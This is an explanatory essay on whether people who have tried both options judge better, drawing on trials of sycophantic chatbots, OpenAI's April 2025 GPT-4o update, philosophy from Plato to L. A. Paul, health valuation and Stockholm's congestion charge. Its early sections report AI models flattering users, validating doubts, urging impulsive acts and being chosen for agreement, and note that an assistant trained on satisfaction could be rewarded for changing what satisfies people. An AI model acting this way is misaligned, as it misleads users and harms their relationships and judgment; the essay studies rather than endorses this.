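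Participants usually preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group. The difference appeared early and persisted, with little sign that it grew in later weeks. The sycophantic group was also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), although they spent as much time with other people. Statistical analysis linked the lower satisfaction to how closely the AI matched friends and family in making people feel understood. The AI may have raised the standard by which people judged their friends, but satisfaction was an exploratory measure and the difference was small.

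Participants felt more understood by the sycophantic AI over the three weeks, whereas those in Kirk and colleagues' trial felt less understood as the weeks passed, especially by the warm versions. The two trials differed in their models, topics and questions. Kirk and colleagues found that their steering vector made the model more sycophantic as well as warmer, so the contrast isn't simply between agreement and warmth. For now, there is no general rule about whether people feel less understood by AI as they keep using it.

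### Do people still choose it once they know the costs?

Ibrahim and colleagues also had 500 people talk briefly to unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging models and choose which one to continue with. The sycophantic model was chosen 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

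These people had tried all three styles, but only for three turns each, and none had taken part in the three-week trial. They had not lived with lower social satisfaction or acted on bad advice. Their choice shows that briefly trying the alternatives does not remove the appeal of sycophancy, but it can't show what someone would choose after experiencing the consequences.

A warning is a weaker substitute for that experience. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real dispute with a sycophantic chatbot. Some saw a permanent banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. Others saw the same banner with an added sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

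Both warning banners made people trust the chatbot less and say they were less likely to return to it, but only by 0.15 and 0.11 standard deviations. The banner that mentioned harm had no larger effect than the one that didn't. Neither banner made people feel less understood, and neither reliably changed how right they thought they had been or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

So people discount sycophancy a little when warned about it, but perhaps not enough to outweigh their enjoyment of the conversation. The experiment lasted only one session, and people can easily assume that a general warning applies to others. Someone who loses a friend after following an AI's encouragement learns something more specific. To test whether such experience changes preferences, researchers could have people from a trial like the three-week one spend the same amount of time with a neutral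 model, show them how their relationships fared with each model, and then let them choose between the two. None of these studies did this.

### Two years of wider use

Much longer exposure does not necessarily change what people say they want. In PRISM-X, the two-year follow-up to PRISM, the share of returning participants who used language models daily had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%. Kirk and colleagues showed each participant their own 2023 description of ideal AI behaviour, and 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. Just under half edited the text, usually lightly, and the only theme that became clearly more common was a wish for personalised guidance.

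This result is the best evidence here against rapid change in people's broader values, but the test was easy to pass because people readily agree with their own earlier words, especially about something as general as honesty or clarity. About two-thirds of the original participants did not return, and the study did not assign people to use AI more or less. The follow-up also asked about stated ideals, and *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cautions that what people say they want from AI may differ from what they prefer in conversation.

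PRISM-X contains an example of that difference. Training a model on the ratings from 2023 made it more sycophantic, by half a point on a ten-point scale, and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user. Participants apparently still liked agreement after two years of growing familiarity with AI. In the follow-up conversations, they preferred the trained models to the original. Among replies of similar length, they rated the more sycophantic ones higher, though they rated specific, concrete content higher still.

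### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A few months before those conversations, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that users' approval had helped to make sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update, fully rolled out on 25 April, flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday, 27 April, to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version the next day.

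During training, OpenAI combines several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The clicks probably contributed, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. But the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment that separated these causes.

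OpenAI had a chance to stop the release. In a small test before launch, users seemed to like the new model. Some of the company's expert testers, who spend considerable time with each new version, thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though none identified the problem as sycophancy. The launch process had no specific test for sycophancy, so OpenAI had to weigh these impressions against favourable numbers. It released the model because of the users' response and later called this the wrong decision.

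The testers had spent longer with the model than a typical test user, which may be why some of them sensed a problem. But they also knew OpenAI's written guidelines for model behavior, which discourage sycophancy, so they may have sensed it because they knew what to look for. The episode also doesn't show that anyone's preferences changed. The full release lasted only a few days, which was too short to show whether people who liked the flattery would have come to depend on it or tired of it, as many participants in Kirk and colleagues' study tired of warmth.

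OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. It promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily instead. Later ratings would help with features that people like at first but tire of. They are less reliable if people have come to miss the assistant or to find their friends less understanding, because an assistant trained on their satisfaction could then earn reward by changing what satisfies them.

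## Does having tried both options make someone a better judge?

OpenAI's promise to weight long-term satisfaction assumes that people judge an assistant better after using it for a while. Philosophers have defended similar ideas for more than two thousand years, arguing that someone who has tried only one of two options has to guess about the other. But trying an option can also change a person, so her verdict may not hold for people who haven't changed in the same way.

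### Plato's three lives

An early version of the argument appears in Book IX of Plato's *Republic*, where Socrates compares people who love wisdom, people who love honour and people who love money. Each group sincerely calls its own life the most pleasant, so a vote would only show which group is largest. Socrates asks instead who is best placed to judge, and he and his companion Glaucon agree that a good judge needs experience, wisdom and reason.

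In Plato's Republic, Socrates and Glaucon decide that the philosopher has the most experience of the pleasures of gain, honour and knowledge. Everyone has known the pleasures of gain since childhood, and anyone who succeeds in their aims receives some honour, whether they are rich, brave or wise. But only the philosopher has experienced the pleasure of knowing the truth. Philosophers are also the most practised at reasoning, so Socrates accepts their ranking, which puts the life of wisdom first and the life of money last.

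*The Republic's Second Question Answered*, a commentary on Book IX, points out that Socrates ranks the lives by how pleasant they are, without claiming that the philosopher's pleasures are nobler. It also gives reasons to doubt that the philosopher has tried everything. Earlier in the dialogue, Socrates admits that the public thinks philosophers vicious or useless, so philosophers may know little about being honoured. Bankers and plumbers can find their work intellectually rewarding, so people who work for money may know more about the pleasures of the mind than Socrates allows.

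Another gap in the argument is that a philosopher who enjoyed sweets and pocket money as a child has sampled the pleasures of gain but has never lived a life devoted to them. Compared with a merchant, he is more like a status-quo rater who has briefly sampled the alternative.

Plato treated experience as neither necessary nor sufficient for good judgment. His Socrates says a wise judge can assess a tyrant's life by imagining himself into the tyrant's character, without becoming a tyrant. He also warns that someone who climbs from the bottom to the middle may believe he has reached the top. Similarly, a person who moves from a terrible assistant to a mediocre one has tried both, but may still overrate the second because of the contrast.

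### Mill's competent judges

The best-known version of the test comes from the English philosopher John Stuart Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1863). Utilitarians hold that actions are right in proportion to the happiness they promote, which Mill understood as pleasure and the absence of pain. Critics called this a doctrine fit for pigs. Mill answered that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity, so he needed a way to tell which were better.

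Mill's solution was to ask people who know both pleasures. He held that one pleasure is more desirable than another if "all or almost all who have experience of both give a decided preference" to it. If they would choose it even knowing that it brings more discontent, and wouldn't give it up for any amount of the other, it is so superior in quality that quantity hardly matters. When the judges disagree, the majority's decision is final. Mill thought it better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied, and he argued that if the fool disagrees, it is because he knows only his own side.

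In the invented panel from earlier, Mill's rule would exclude the status-quo raters, however many there were. It would favor style B, which experienced raters prefer 80% of the time.

But Mill requires more than exposure. His judges must be equally able to appreciate and enjoy both pleasures, and must set aside both the further consequences of each and any feeling that they ought to prefer one. Their preference must be considered, because people often give in to an immediate pleasure that they know to be worse. They must also be in the habit of observing themselves. Using each of two assistants for six months would meet only the exposure requirement.

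How much experience a judge needs depends on the option. Hales, in *Mill v. Miller, or Higher and Lower Pleasures*, applies the test to beer and argues that a single sip doesn't make anyone an authority, since a discriminating palate takes time and effort to acquire. He also recommends comparing only things of the same kind, such as one porter with another. Mill more boldly called it an unquestionable fact that qualified judges prefer a life that uses their higher faculties, but cited no survey.

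### Is the verdict evidence, or does it settle the matter?

The judges' preference could be evidence that one pleasure is better, or could be what makes it better. Saunders, in *J. S. Mill's Conception of Utility* (2010), defends the first reading. He compares Mill's judges to a jury, which tries to find out whether the defendant committed the crime but doesn't make it true by voting. Mill's appeal to a majority supports this reading, because it implies that some competent judges can be wrong. The majority can be wrong too, just as the highest court can make a mistake that nobody can overturn.

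Hales similarly concludes that it makes more sense to think experts have learned to detect qualities already in a beer than to think their desires make it good. If their desires made it good, they would have had no reason to prefer it to another beer in the first place. And if they all came to prefer the worst lager tomorrow, it would become the best beer.

Bifford (1999), in *Judgments of Intrinsic Value in Mill's Utilitarianism*, objects that polling people who have experienced both pleasures shows only what they desire. To show that one pleasure is better in itself, Mill would need a standard independent of anyone's preferences, and his theory doesn't supply one. The best reply is that there may be no other evidence. As Mill points out, we can't tell which of two pains is sharper without asking people who have felt both.

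If the verdict is only evidence, its strength depends on what kind of mistakes the judges make. Suppose 101 judges each have a 60% chance of being right and make their mistakes independently. The majority will then be right about 98% of the time, an example of the jury theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. But if experience misleads the judges in the same direction, so that each has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 2% of the time. Asking more people with the same experience would then make a shared error look more certain.

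### A better-informed version of yourself

Few people have tried every option that matters to them. Some twentieth-century philosophers therefore replaced Mill's panel with an imaginary, much better-informed version of the person herself. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) traces these full-information theories to Mill. They hold, roughly, that something is good for you if you would want it, for yourself as you are, once you fully understood what it would be like. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may not want it and still benefit from eating it, because she would love it.

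Full-information theories give more weight to differences between people than Mill's test does. Under Mill's test, poetry is better than card games if most people who have tried both prefer it, even if you would never come to agree. In a full-information theory, only what an informed version of you would want matters.

In 1979, the American philosopher Richard Brandt proposed that people should test a desire by confronting it with the relevant facts, vividly and repeatedly, to see whether it survives. He called this process cognitive psychotherapy. *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman, 1988) discusses the example of a Harvard professor who receives a job offer from Los Angeles. Brandt advises the professor to ask whether he would prefer the new job after this process.

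Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, bases what is good for a person, A, on the advice of an idealized version of him, A+. A+ has the same starting character as A but complete knowledge of himself and his situation, a perfect imagination and no faults in reasoning about means and ends. What is good for A is what A+ would want A to want if A+ were about to find himself in A's place. The two may want different things for themselves. For example, A+ has no use for more information because he already has it all, but he may still want A to seek it.

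Railton's example is Lonnie, a homesick traveller with an upset stomach who craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. Lonnie-Plus, a fully informed version of Lonnie, knows this and would want Lonnie to want clear fluids. Railton thinks the fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body and circumstances, not because Lonnie-Plus recommends them. Those facts also explain why Lonnie-Plus gives the advice, so here too the ideal judge detects what is good rather than creating it.

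Other full-information theorists hold that the informed desire itself makes something good. David Enoch argued in 2005 that this view leaves them no good reason to prefer informed desires to ordinary ones. We repair a watch because the correct time doesn't depend on what the watch reads. Enoch thinks improving someone's desires likewise makes sense only if those desires are supposed to track a good that exists independently of them.

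Sobel replies with the example of an ice cream tasting. To find out which flavour someone likes best, we might cleanse her palate between tastings, make sure she is equally hungry each time and vary the order of the flavours. We can do this without knowing in advance which flavour ought to win, because we only want her to respond to each flavour as it really is, without interference from toothpaste or the previous spoonful. Someone whose desire for an option is based on a false picture of it in a sense wants something other than the real option.

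The best defence of the experienced judge is that using an option corrects her beliefs about it, without anyone having to decide beforehand which option she should choose. The objections that follow all concern other effects experience might have on her.

### When a judge can no longer enjoy the simpler option

Mill acknowledges that some people try the higher pleasures and then abandon them, and that many who begin life with enthusiasm for everything noble later sink into indolence and selfishness. These people have known both ways of life, so they appear to be qualified judges who disagree with him. Mill answers that they lost the capacity for the higher pleasures before they settled for the lower ones. He calls this capacity "a very tender plant" and says it dies if people's work and company don't exercise it.

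The same loss could happen in the other direction. A wine lover who has spent years training her palate may no longer enjoy cheap wine. She prefers an expensive bottle partly because the cheap one has become worse for her, so her preference is little help to an ordinary drinker deciding whether the expensive one is worth the money.

Mill has a consistent reply, because he requires judges to be equally capable of enjoying both pleasures. This excludes the jaded wine lover for the same reason as the lapsed idealist. But the reply works only if we can detect a lost capacity without relying on the judge's choice. If we assume that everyone who chooses the lower pleasure has lost the ability to enjoy the higher one, and disqualify them for it, the higher pleasure will always win.

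A fairer check would measure enjoyment separately. We could serve the wine lover a cheap wine without showing her the label, or ask her to drink only cheap wine for a month, and see whether she enjoys it again. A rater who has moved to long, detailed answers could spend a few weeks with short ones before comparing the two. If she still can't enjoy them, her preference for detail may be sincere and well informed about her own case, but it is weaker evidence of what is better for people who like short answers.

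### Comparing the present with a memory

Even a judge who can still appreciate both options usually compares the one in front of her with a memory of the other, and her current state can affect how she views the earlier one. In Book IX of the Republic, Socrates remarks that sick people say nothing is pleasanter than health, although they didn't think it the greatest pleasure while they had it. They have experienced both conditions, but illness has changed how they judge health.

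Someone who switched from a terse assistant to a chatty one six months ago faces the same problem. She may remember that the terse replies were short but forget how restful they were, or she may remember little beyond a few bad replies. Past experience with an option doesn't guarantee an accurate memory of it.

One reply, which Gerald Beaulieu developed in a 1997 thesis, is that a good enough memory could let a person appreciate viewpoints she no longer holds. Ordinary life gives this some support, since people can usually say which of two films they enjoyed more even if they saw them a week apart. For choices like these, memory is imperfect evidence but still worth considering.

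Raters who can go back to an earlier option can refresh their memory of it. Alternating between two assistants and varying which comes first would also reduce the lingering effect of one on how they judge the other. This fails if using the first assistant permanently changes how they experience the second.

### Can one person appreciate both lives?

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that having tried both options often makes someone a better judge. A full-information theory requires a judge who understands every life a person could lead, and Sobel considered how anyone could acquire that understanding.

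The judge might learn about each life from reports. But some experiences contain information that no description conveys, which is why experience seemed to matter. Alternatively, she might live the lives one after another and remember them all, but the earlier lives would then change how she experienced the later ones. Sobel gives the example of a first kiss, which nobody can experience after many kisses as they would have if they had never kissed anyone.

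To avoid this, the judge could forget each life before beginning the next and recover all the memories at the end. She would then have experienced every life fresh, but her verdicts would conflict. Each would have made sense within the life that produced it, and she would have no obvious way to decide between them. Sobel, quoted in Murphy (1999), says that the limitations removed by full information "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". For example, a quiet life may be satisfying partly because the person living it doesn't know the alternatives.

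*Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati, 1995) makes a related argument about character, which Norlin (1995) explains in a review. Eating liquorice ice cream rather than peach doesn't leave you with different tastes. But someone choosing between living attentively and kindly towards other people and staying stubbornly insensitive to them is also choosing which sensibilities to develop and which to stifle. Fully appreciating either life requires being a certain sort of person. A judge who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own with which to prefer one.

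Norlin replies that Rosati shows that such a judge is hard to imagine, but not that one is impossible. He adds that the argument applies only to a judge who knows everything about her options. We could ask instead what a person would want if she knew as much as she was capable of knowing.

gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, a forum post that reconstructs Sobel's argument, similarly suggests that it depends on requiring a judge who never makes mistakes. Without that requirement, a judge with incomplete information may still be useful. The post describes one proposal to compare lives two at a time and accept a ranking that is accurate without being perfectly precise. A reader of the post adds that if some well-informed versions of a person would recommend one life and some another, we could conclude that neither life is better for her.

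These replies seem adequate for most everyday comparisons. After a month with one style of answer, a person can probably still appreciate another almost as well as before, and an approximate ranking is still useful if some distortion remains. The replies are less convincing for a choice such as whether to confide in an AI companion throughout one's teens, because nobody can live through those years twice and the choice may affect what sort of person one becomes.

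### When experience changes the standard

So far the question has been whether a judge can see both options accurately. The philosopher L. A. Paul raised a different problem in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences, such as tasting a durian, teach you something you could not have learned any other way. Some also change what you care about. Paul calls an experience transformative if it does both, and her main real-life example is having a first child.

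She also imagines that you could become a vampire, as all your friends already have. They tell you that their new lives are wonderful and that you can't understand those lives while you remain human. They have tried both and are unanimous, so Mill's test seems to favour becoming a vampire. But your friends are judging by vampires' standards, which you don't yet have, and you may find the thought of acquiring them horrible.

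One reply is that you don't need to know what an experience feels like to predict whether you'll be glad of it. If hundreds of people who used to resemble you are glad that they made a change, you can reasonably expect to be glad too. People choose restaurants in a strange town this way, and such predictions work well. But they don't answer Paul's deeper question of whether being glad by a new standard should count in favour of the change for someone who holds the old one. Paul suggests asking whether you want to discover who you would become.

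Experience doesn't always make people endorse what they have. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist imagines someone who knows she will prefer being single if she marries and prefer being married if she stays single. Married people whose preferences shift the same way have tried both, and they would advise her to stay single. If she takes their advice, she will wish she had married. Their advice is sincere and based on experience, but it doesn't give her a stable standard for choosing.

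Railton anticipated part of this difficulty in a footnote. Giving a person all the information she needs to identify her interests may disturb her psychology and so change the interests we are trying to measure. He noted that surveys of ordinary preferences have the same problem, since reflecting on a preference can change it. He saw this as a reason to study the disturbance and correct for it rather than to doubt that people have real interests.

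His comparison with measurement helps because it treats the problem as one of degree. An experience can replace most of a person's standards, as becoming a vampire would, or hardly any, as switching keyboards does. Experiments can show how much using an AI assistant for months changes people's standards, and the trials of repeated use suggest that the effect is usually small.

### Advice to someone who hasn't changed

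A judge may be right about what is best for herself and still be a poor guide for someone else. Rosati's other objection to full-information theories is that a person's good has to connect with what she cares about. Suppose a woman freely points out her friends' faults. A fully informed version of her would feel the friends' discomfort and might want her to stop. But if the woman lacks empathy, that wish may not motivate her. As Norlin puts it, someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to order a chocolate pie just because a chocolate-obsessed version of her would want it.

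Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's motivations include her ideals. If the blunt woman wishes she were kinder, she already has a reason to listen to her more sympathetic self. Sobel makes a similar point about simple tastes. A person who would enjoy butter pecan ice cream has no reason to feel alienated from it merely because she hasn't tried it. In both cases the advice appeals to something the person already has, either an ideal or a capacity for enjoyment.

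Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, imagines that your fully informed self undergoes a religious conversion that the facts permit but don't require. Your converted self now wants you to convert too, but you have no reason to, even though he knows everything you know and more. Shemmer therefore proposes that advice should count only if it could in principle be justified to you, or at least to someone you have good reason to trust.

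Experienced raters can pass this test when they report what an option is like. Someone who has used both styles of answer might say that she once lost an afternoon because the short answers left out exceptions. A status-quo rater who values her time can use that information without changing her values. On matters like this, the experienced rater has strong authority, and the status-quo rater would need a good reason to disagree.

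If the experienced rater says only that she now prefers the long answers, her authority is weaker. She may prefer them because of the lost afternoon, or because sheit grew to like detail as she used them. If her taste changed, her preference is still good evidence about what suits her, but it supports the same choice for the status-quo rater only if he would enjoy detail as he is now or would welcome coming to enjoy it. A preference label doesn't record why she prefers the long answers or what he would want.

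## What happens when experienced and inexperienced judges are compared?

Researchers in medicine, transport and AI writing have asked people with and without experience of something to judge it. The two groups often disagree, but it is hard to tell whether experience is the reason, because experienced judges usually differ from the others in another way too. Most often, they are still living with the thing they are judging.

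### Putting a number on an illness

A health service that can't pay for every treatment needs a way to compare a drug that relieves pain with one that prolongs life. Many use the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which multiplies years of life by a score for their quality, where perfect health counts as 1 and being dead as 0.

One way to get this number is the time trade-off, in which people say how many years of life they would give up to be healthy. Someone who considers ten years with a condition as good as seven years in full health values the condition at 7 ÷ 10 = 0.7.

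Researchers can ask people who have a condition to rate life with it, or describe the condition to people who don't have it and ask them. Patients often give higher ratings, and whether using their ratings helps them depends on the treatment. Suppose that, on a scale where 0 is death and 1 is full health, patients rate a condition at 0.8 and the public rates it at 0.5. A cure then adds 0.2 QALYs a year by the patients' rating and 0.5 by the public's, so the public's rating makes the cure look more cost-effective. But a drug that keeps people alive without curing them adds 0.8 QALYs a year by the patients' rating and only 0.5 by the public's.

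### Why patients and the public disagree

Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues (2020), in *Whom should we ask?*, reviewed 82 papers that argue about whether patients' or the public's valuations are more accurate. They counted 16 arguments for patients and 19 for the public.

Much of the case for relying on patients' judgments rests on what healthy people fail to imagine. Any description of an illness is incomplete, and it draws attention to what the illness takes away rather than what it leaves unchanged. Healthy people tend to picture the shock of falling ill rather than the years that follow, and they underestimate how much patients adapt. A cyclist who becomes paraplegic may take up a wheelchair sport. Other patients get better at using the abilities they still have, or change their goals.

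Supporters of public valuations regard some of these changes as distortions. Patients may deny how ill they are, forget what full health was like, lower their expectations or recalibrate the rating scale. Learning to want only what one can still have can be a reason to trust patients, because healthy people don't foresee this adaptation, or a reason to discount their contentment.

Both sides also argue that people are bad at telling apart conditions far from their own. A healthy person may think being paralysed on one side of the body is about equally terrible with or without the loss of speech, but being able to speak makes a large difference to someone living with either condition. Patients, in turn, may miss small differences near full health. If raters of AI answers are similar, someone who has never used a detailed assistant might know whether she wants one but be poor at telling a good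 one from a mediocre one.

Another worry is that patients will exaggerate their suffering to get treatments funded. Helgesson and colleagues reply that patients often rate their own health higher than the public would, which makes treatments that improve health look less valuable. This only partly answers the worry, because a high rating makes treatments that extend life look more valuable.

Helgesson and colleagues tentatively favour patients as judges of health, because people who have a condition generally know more about it. They say this case would be weaker if evidence showed that patients are no better informed than people who read a description of the condition. They set aside the popular argument that taxpayers should be the judges because they pay, since it concerns who should have a say rather than who is most accurate.

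### England asks the public and Sweden starts with patients

Agencies in both countries revised their rules in 2026. Patients in both countries can describe their health with a questionnaire such as the EQ-5D, which covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The newer version has five levels of difficulty in each area, giving 3,125 combinations. A formula called a value set turns each combination into a number. The main disagreement is about whose judgments should determine that formula.

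In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) uses the public's preferences to value quality of life. According to NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026), its manuals call for preferences from a representative sample of the UK population, and researchers must collect them by having people choose between options. Lamb (2026), in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, an article for the drug industry's trade body, reports that NICE confirmed a new public value set on 27 August. According to slides from NICE (2025), the set draws on the preferences of 1,200 people.

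The old value set used data from the early 1990s, and NICE argued that people's views of what matters about their health have probably changed since then. In a sample of 39 past decisions, the new set lowered the estimated cost of gaining a QALY with cancer medicines by a median of 12%. For medicines that improved quality of life in other conditions without extending life, it raised the estimated cost by a median of 59%. The questionnaire and research methods also changed, so changing values can't explain all of the difference. Still, the results of a formula can depend heavily on whose preferences go into it and when researchers collected them.

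Sweden's Dental and Pharmaceutical Benefits Agency (TLV) requires quality-of-life figures to come from asking patients with the condition how they experience their health. The rule appears in its guidelines on drug subsidies and prices, *Allmänna riktlinjer för subvention och prissättning av läkemedel* (2026), and has applied since 1 October. Companies must either use a direct method, such as the time trade-off, or give patients a questionnaire and state which value set they used.

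TLV doesn't require a particular value set, so the wording seems to allow one based on the public's judgments. Companies can instead use the value sets in *Experience-Based Swedish TTO and VAS Value Sets for EQ-5D-5L Health States* (Burström, Teni and colleagues, 2020), which are based on people's judgments of the health states they were living in. Earlier Swedish guidance, which Helgesson and colleagues quote, explicitly preferred the valuations of people with the condition.

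### Patients who went back to normal

Comparing patients with the public can't show whether patients give higher values because they have experienced the condition or because they have it now. In *Misremembering colostomies?*, Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006) separated these explanations by including people who had recovered.

A colostomy is an operation that brings part of the bowel to an opening in the abdomen, where a bag collects waste. Surgeons can reverse some colostomies. Smith and colleagues surveyed 195 current and former colostomy patients by post, 100 of whom had had the operation reversed and regained normal bowel function. They also recruited 567 members of the public online. They asked current patients, former patients and the public to value life with a colostomy using the time trade-off, and also looked at how people rated their current quality of life.

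| Group | People | Has lived with a colostomy? | Has one now? | Value given to life with a colostomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current patients | 95 | Yes | Yes | Much higher than former patients' |
| Former patients | 100 | Yes | No | Similar to the public's |
| Public | 567 | Generally no | Generally no | Similar to former patients' |

Former colostomy patients answered like people who had never had the operation, rather than like current patients. The valuations depended on whether people had a colostomy now, and past experience seemed to make little difference. This suggests that living with a colostomy hadn't taught patients anything lasting that the public didn't know.

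Smith and colleagues suggest that former patients didn't remember their experience accurately and instead relied on a theory of how a colostomy must have affected them. For example, a woman who is delighted to have normal bowel function again might infer that life with the colostomy was miserable, even if she was fairly content at the time.

Current patients had also experienced both conditions, because they lived without a colostomy before the operation. Both groups of patients therefore meet the exposure requirement in Mill's test, yet they disagree sharply.

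The study doesn't show which group was right. Current patients may have been better informed if former patients had forgotten what life with a colostomy was like. Or current patients may have talked themselves into accepting something that former patients correctly remembered as unpleasant. The groups may also have differed from the start. Someone who expects a reversal in a few months has less reason to adapt than someone whose colostomy is permanent, and so may never have valued life with a colostomy highly. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to question the same patients before and after a reversal.

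### Stockholm's congestion charge

Stockholm began a trial of congestion charges in January 2006, making drivers pay to cross a boundary around the inner city. The charges were unpopular, and the city's mayor had promised not to introduce them. *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* (Eliasson, 2014) compared six surveys that asked people how they would vote in a referendum on the charges. The table leaves out people who answered "don't know".

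| Survey | Stage | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Before the trial | 43% |
| 2005 | Shortly before the trial | 34% |
| April 2006 | Four months into the trial | 53% |
| December 2007 | After the charges became permanent | 65% |
| 2010 | Permanent charges | 67% |
| 2011 | Permanent charges | 68% |

The surveys covered slightly different areas, but Eliasson found that this made little difference. A separate comparison with Helsinki and Lyon also suggests that experience changed attitudes in Stockholm. Residents of Helsinki and Lyon viewed congestion charges much as Stockholm's residents had before the trial, and the cities were similar in most other respects that affect attitudes, such as concern for the environment.

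Support for the charges changed much more than beliefs about their benefits, so seeing the charges work probably doesn't fully explain the change in support. Traffic across the boundary did fall by about 22%, and congestion fell by 30–50%. More people thought the charges reduced congestion once the trial began, but by 2010 and 2011 this belief had returned to roughly its 2004 level, while support remained high.

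Even among people who thought the charges had no effect on congestion, the share in favour more than tripled from its lowest point. Self-interest doesn't explain the change either, since support rose from 15% to 53% among car owners who often paid the charge, and also rose among people without cars.

Eliasson suggests that some people may have raised their standard for a "large" benefit as they got used to lighter traffic. Such scale recalibration could hide some of the growth in people's belief that the charges worked. Others may have been relieved that the problems they feared, such as overcrowded public transport, didn't happen. Eliasson doubts that relief was enough to explain such a large and lasting rise among all groups.

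Public debate also changed. Before the trial, 39% of newspaper articles on the charges were negative and 3% were positive. Afterwards, 22% were negative and 42% were positive. Eliasson argues that people with no settled view of a new policy borrow their attitude from a familiar one, so their view of a charge depends partly on whether they think of it as a tax or as a measure to protect the environment. Stockholm's residents were therefore hearing a different argument about the charges while living with them.

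### Preferring whatever is in place

Gothenburg introduced congestion charges in January 2013, and support rose there too. Börjesson, Eliasson and Hamilton (2014), in *Why experience changes attitudes to congestion pricing*, ran a postal survey before and after the change to measure how much each possible explanation contributed to the rise. They considered unexpected costs and benefits, the use of the revenue, and shifts in how people framed the issue and in their attitudes to subjects such as taxation and the environment.

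Börjesson and colleagues conclude that the main cause of the change was status quo bias, the tendency to favour an arrangement because it is already in place. Some of the other factors contributed a little, but none of the change came from benefits being larger than people had expected.

Status quo bias can reverse a person's choice even if her beliefs and tastes stay the same. One possible mechanism is loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. Suppose a charge of 20 kronor a trip would save a driver time she values at 15 kronor, and she counts losses double. Before the charge, she compares a gain of 15 with a loss that feels like 40, so she opposes it. Once the charge is in place, abolishing it would save her 20 kronor, but losing the time saved would feel like a loss of 30, so she opposes abolition.

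This driver consistently opposes change, but her second answer isn't better informed than her first. If raters of AI systems are like her, people who know only the old assistant will be biased towards it, and people who have switched will be biased towards the new one. Counting only the experienced raters would then replace one bias with the other. However, loss aversion over time and money can't fully explain why support rose in Stockholm, because it also rose among people who had no car.

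### A vote with the charges switched off

Stockholm switched off its trial congestion charges before the referendum of September 2006, so residents voted after living with the charges and then without them. Their position was similar to that of patients whose colostomies have been reversed. In the city itself, 53% voted to keep the charges.

The April survey had also found 53% support, but it covered the whole county, and support tended to be about three points higher in the city. Support among city residents may therefore have slipped from about 56% once the charges stopped. That would be a small drop compared with the rise since 2005, when county support was 34%. Unlike the former colostomy patients, Stockholm's residents didn't return to the views of people without the experience.

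A simple account of status quo bias doesn't easily explain this, because the charges weren't in force when people voted for them. Perhaps the trial removed fears that didn't come back when it ended. Or perhaps residents already saw the charges as normal and the free roads as an interruption. The charges had been off for less than five months, and a vote after several years might have gone differently.

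### Changes that people didn't notice

Many people in Stockholm seem to have forgotten that they changed their minds. Between the 2005 and 2006 surveys, the share who would vote for the charges rose from 30% to 49%, this time counting undecided people in the total. In the 2006 survey, 29% of respondents supported the charges and said they had become more positive that year. When respondents were asked about the same period in the 2007 survey, only 13% said they had become more positive. That is less than the 19-point rise in support, even though some existing supporters must have become more positive too.

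Eliasson estimates that people failed to notice more than half of the change in their attitudes. The surveys didn't show them their old answers, so this is a failure of memory rather than a refusal to admit a change. They also missed much of the change in their driving. The cuts they reported added up to a 5–10% fall in car trips across the boundary, but private trips fell by about 30%.

A developer who asks raters whether their tastes have changed could therefore miss most of the change. Test-retest comparisons would be a better guide.

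### Trained and untrained readers of AI writing

In studies of writing, the experienced judges usually have training. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading US master's programmes in creative writing, and 516 college-educated general readers. The writers and three AI models each wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors. Readers then compared a human passage with an AI one, without knowing which was which. They chose the better-written passage in some comparisons and the closer imitation of the author in others.

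At first, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions and 20 sample passages as the writers. The researchers then fine-tuned (further trained) a separate version of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. The table shows how often readers chose the AI passage. The figures for prompted models follow from the study's odds ratios.

| Readers and question | Prompted AI | Fine-tuned AI |
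|---|---|---|
| Trained readers, writing quality | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, writing quality | 57% | 70% |
| Trained readers, closeness to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| General readers, closeness to the author's style | 51% | 80% |

With prompted models, trained readers clearly thought the human passages were better written, while general readers leaned towards the AI passages. Fine-tuning the models led both groups to prefer the AI passages and narrowed the gap between the two groups on quality from about 30 percentage points to 12.

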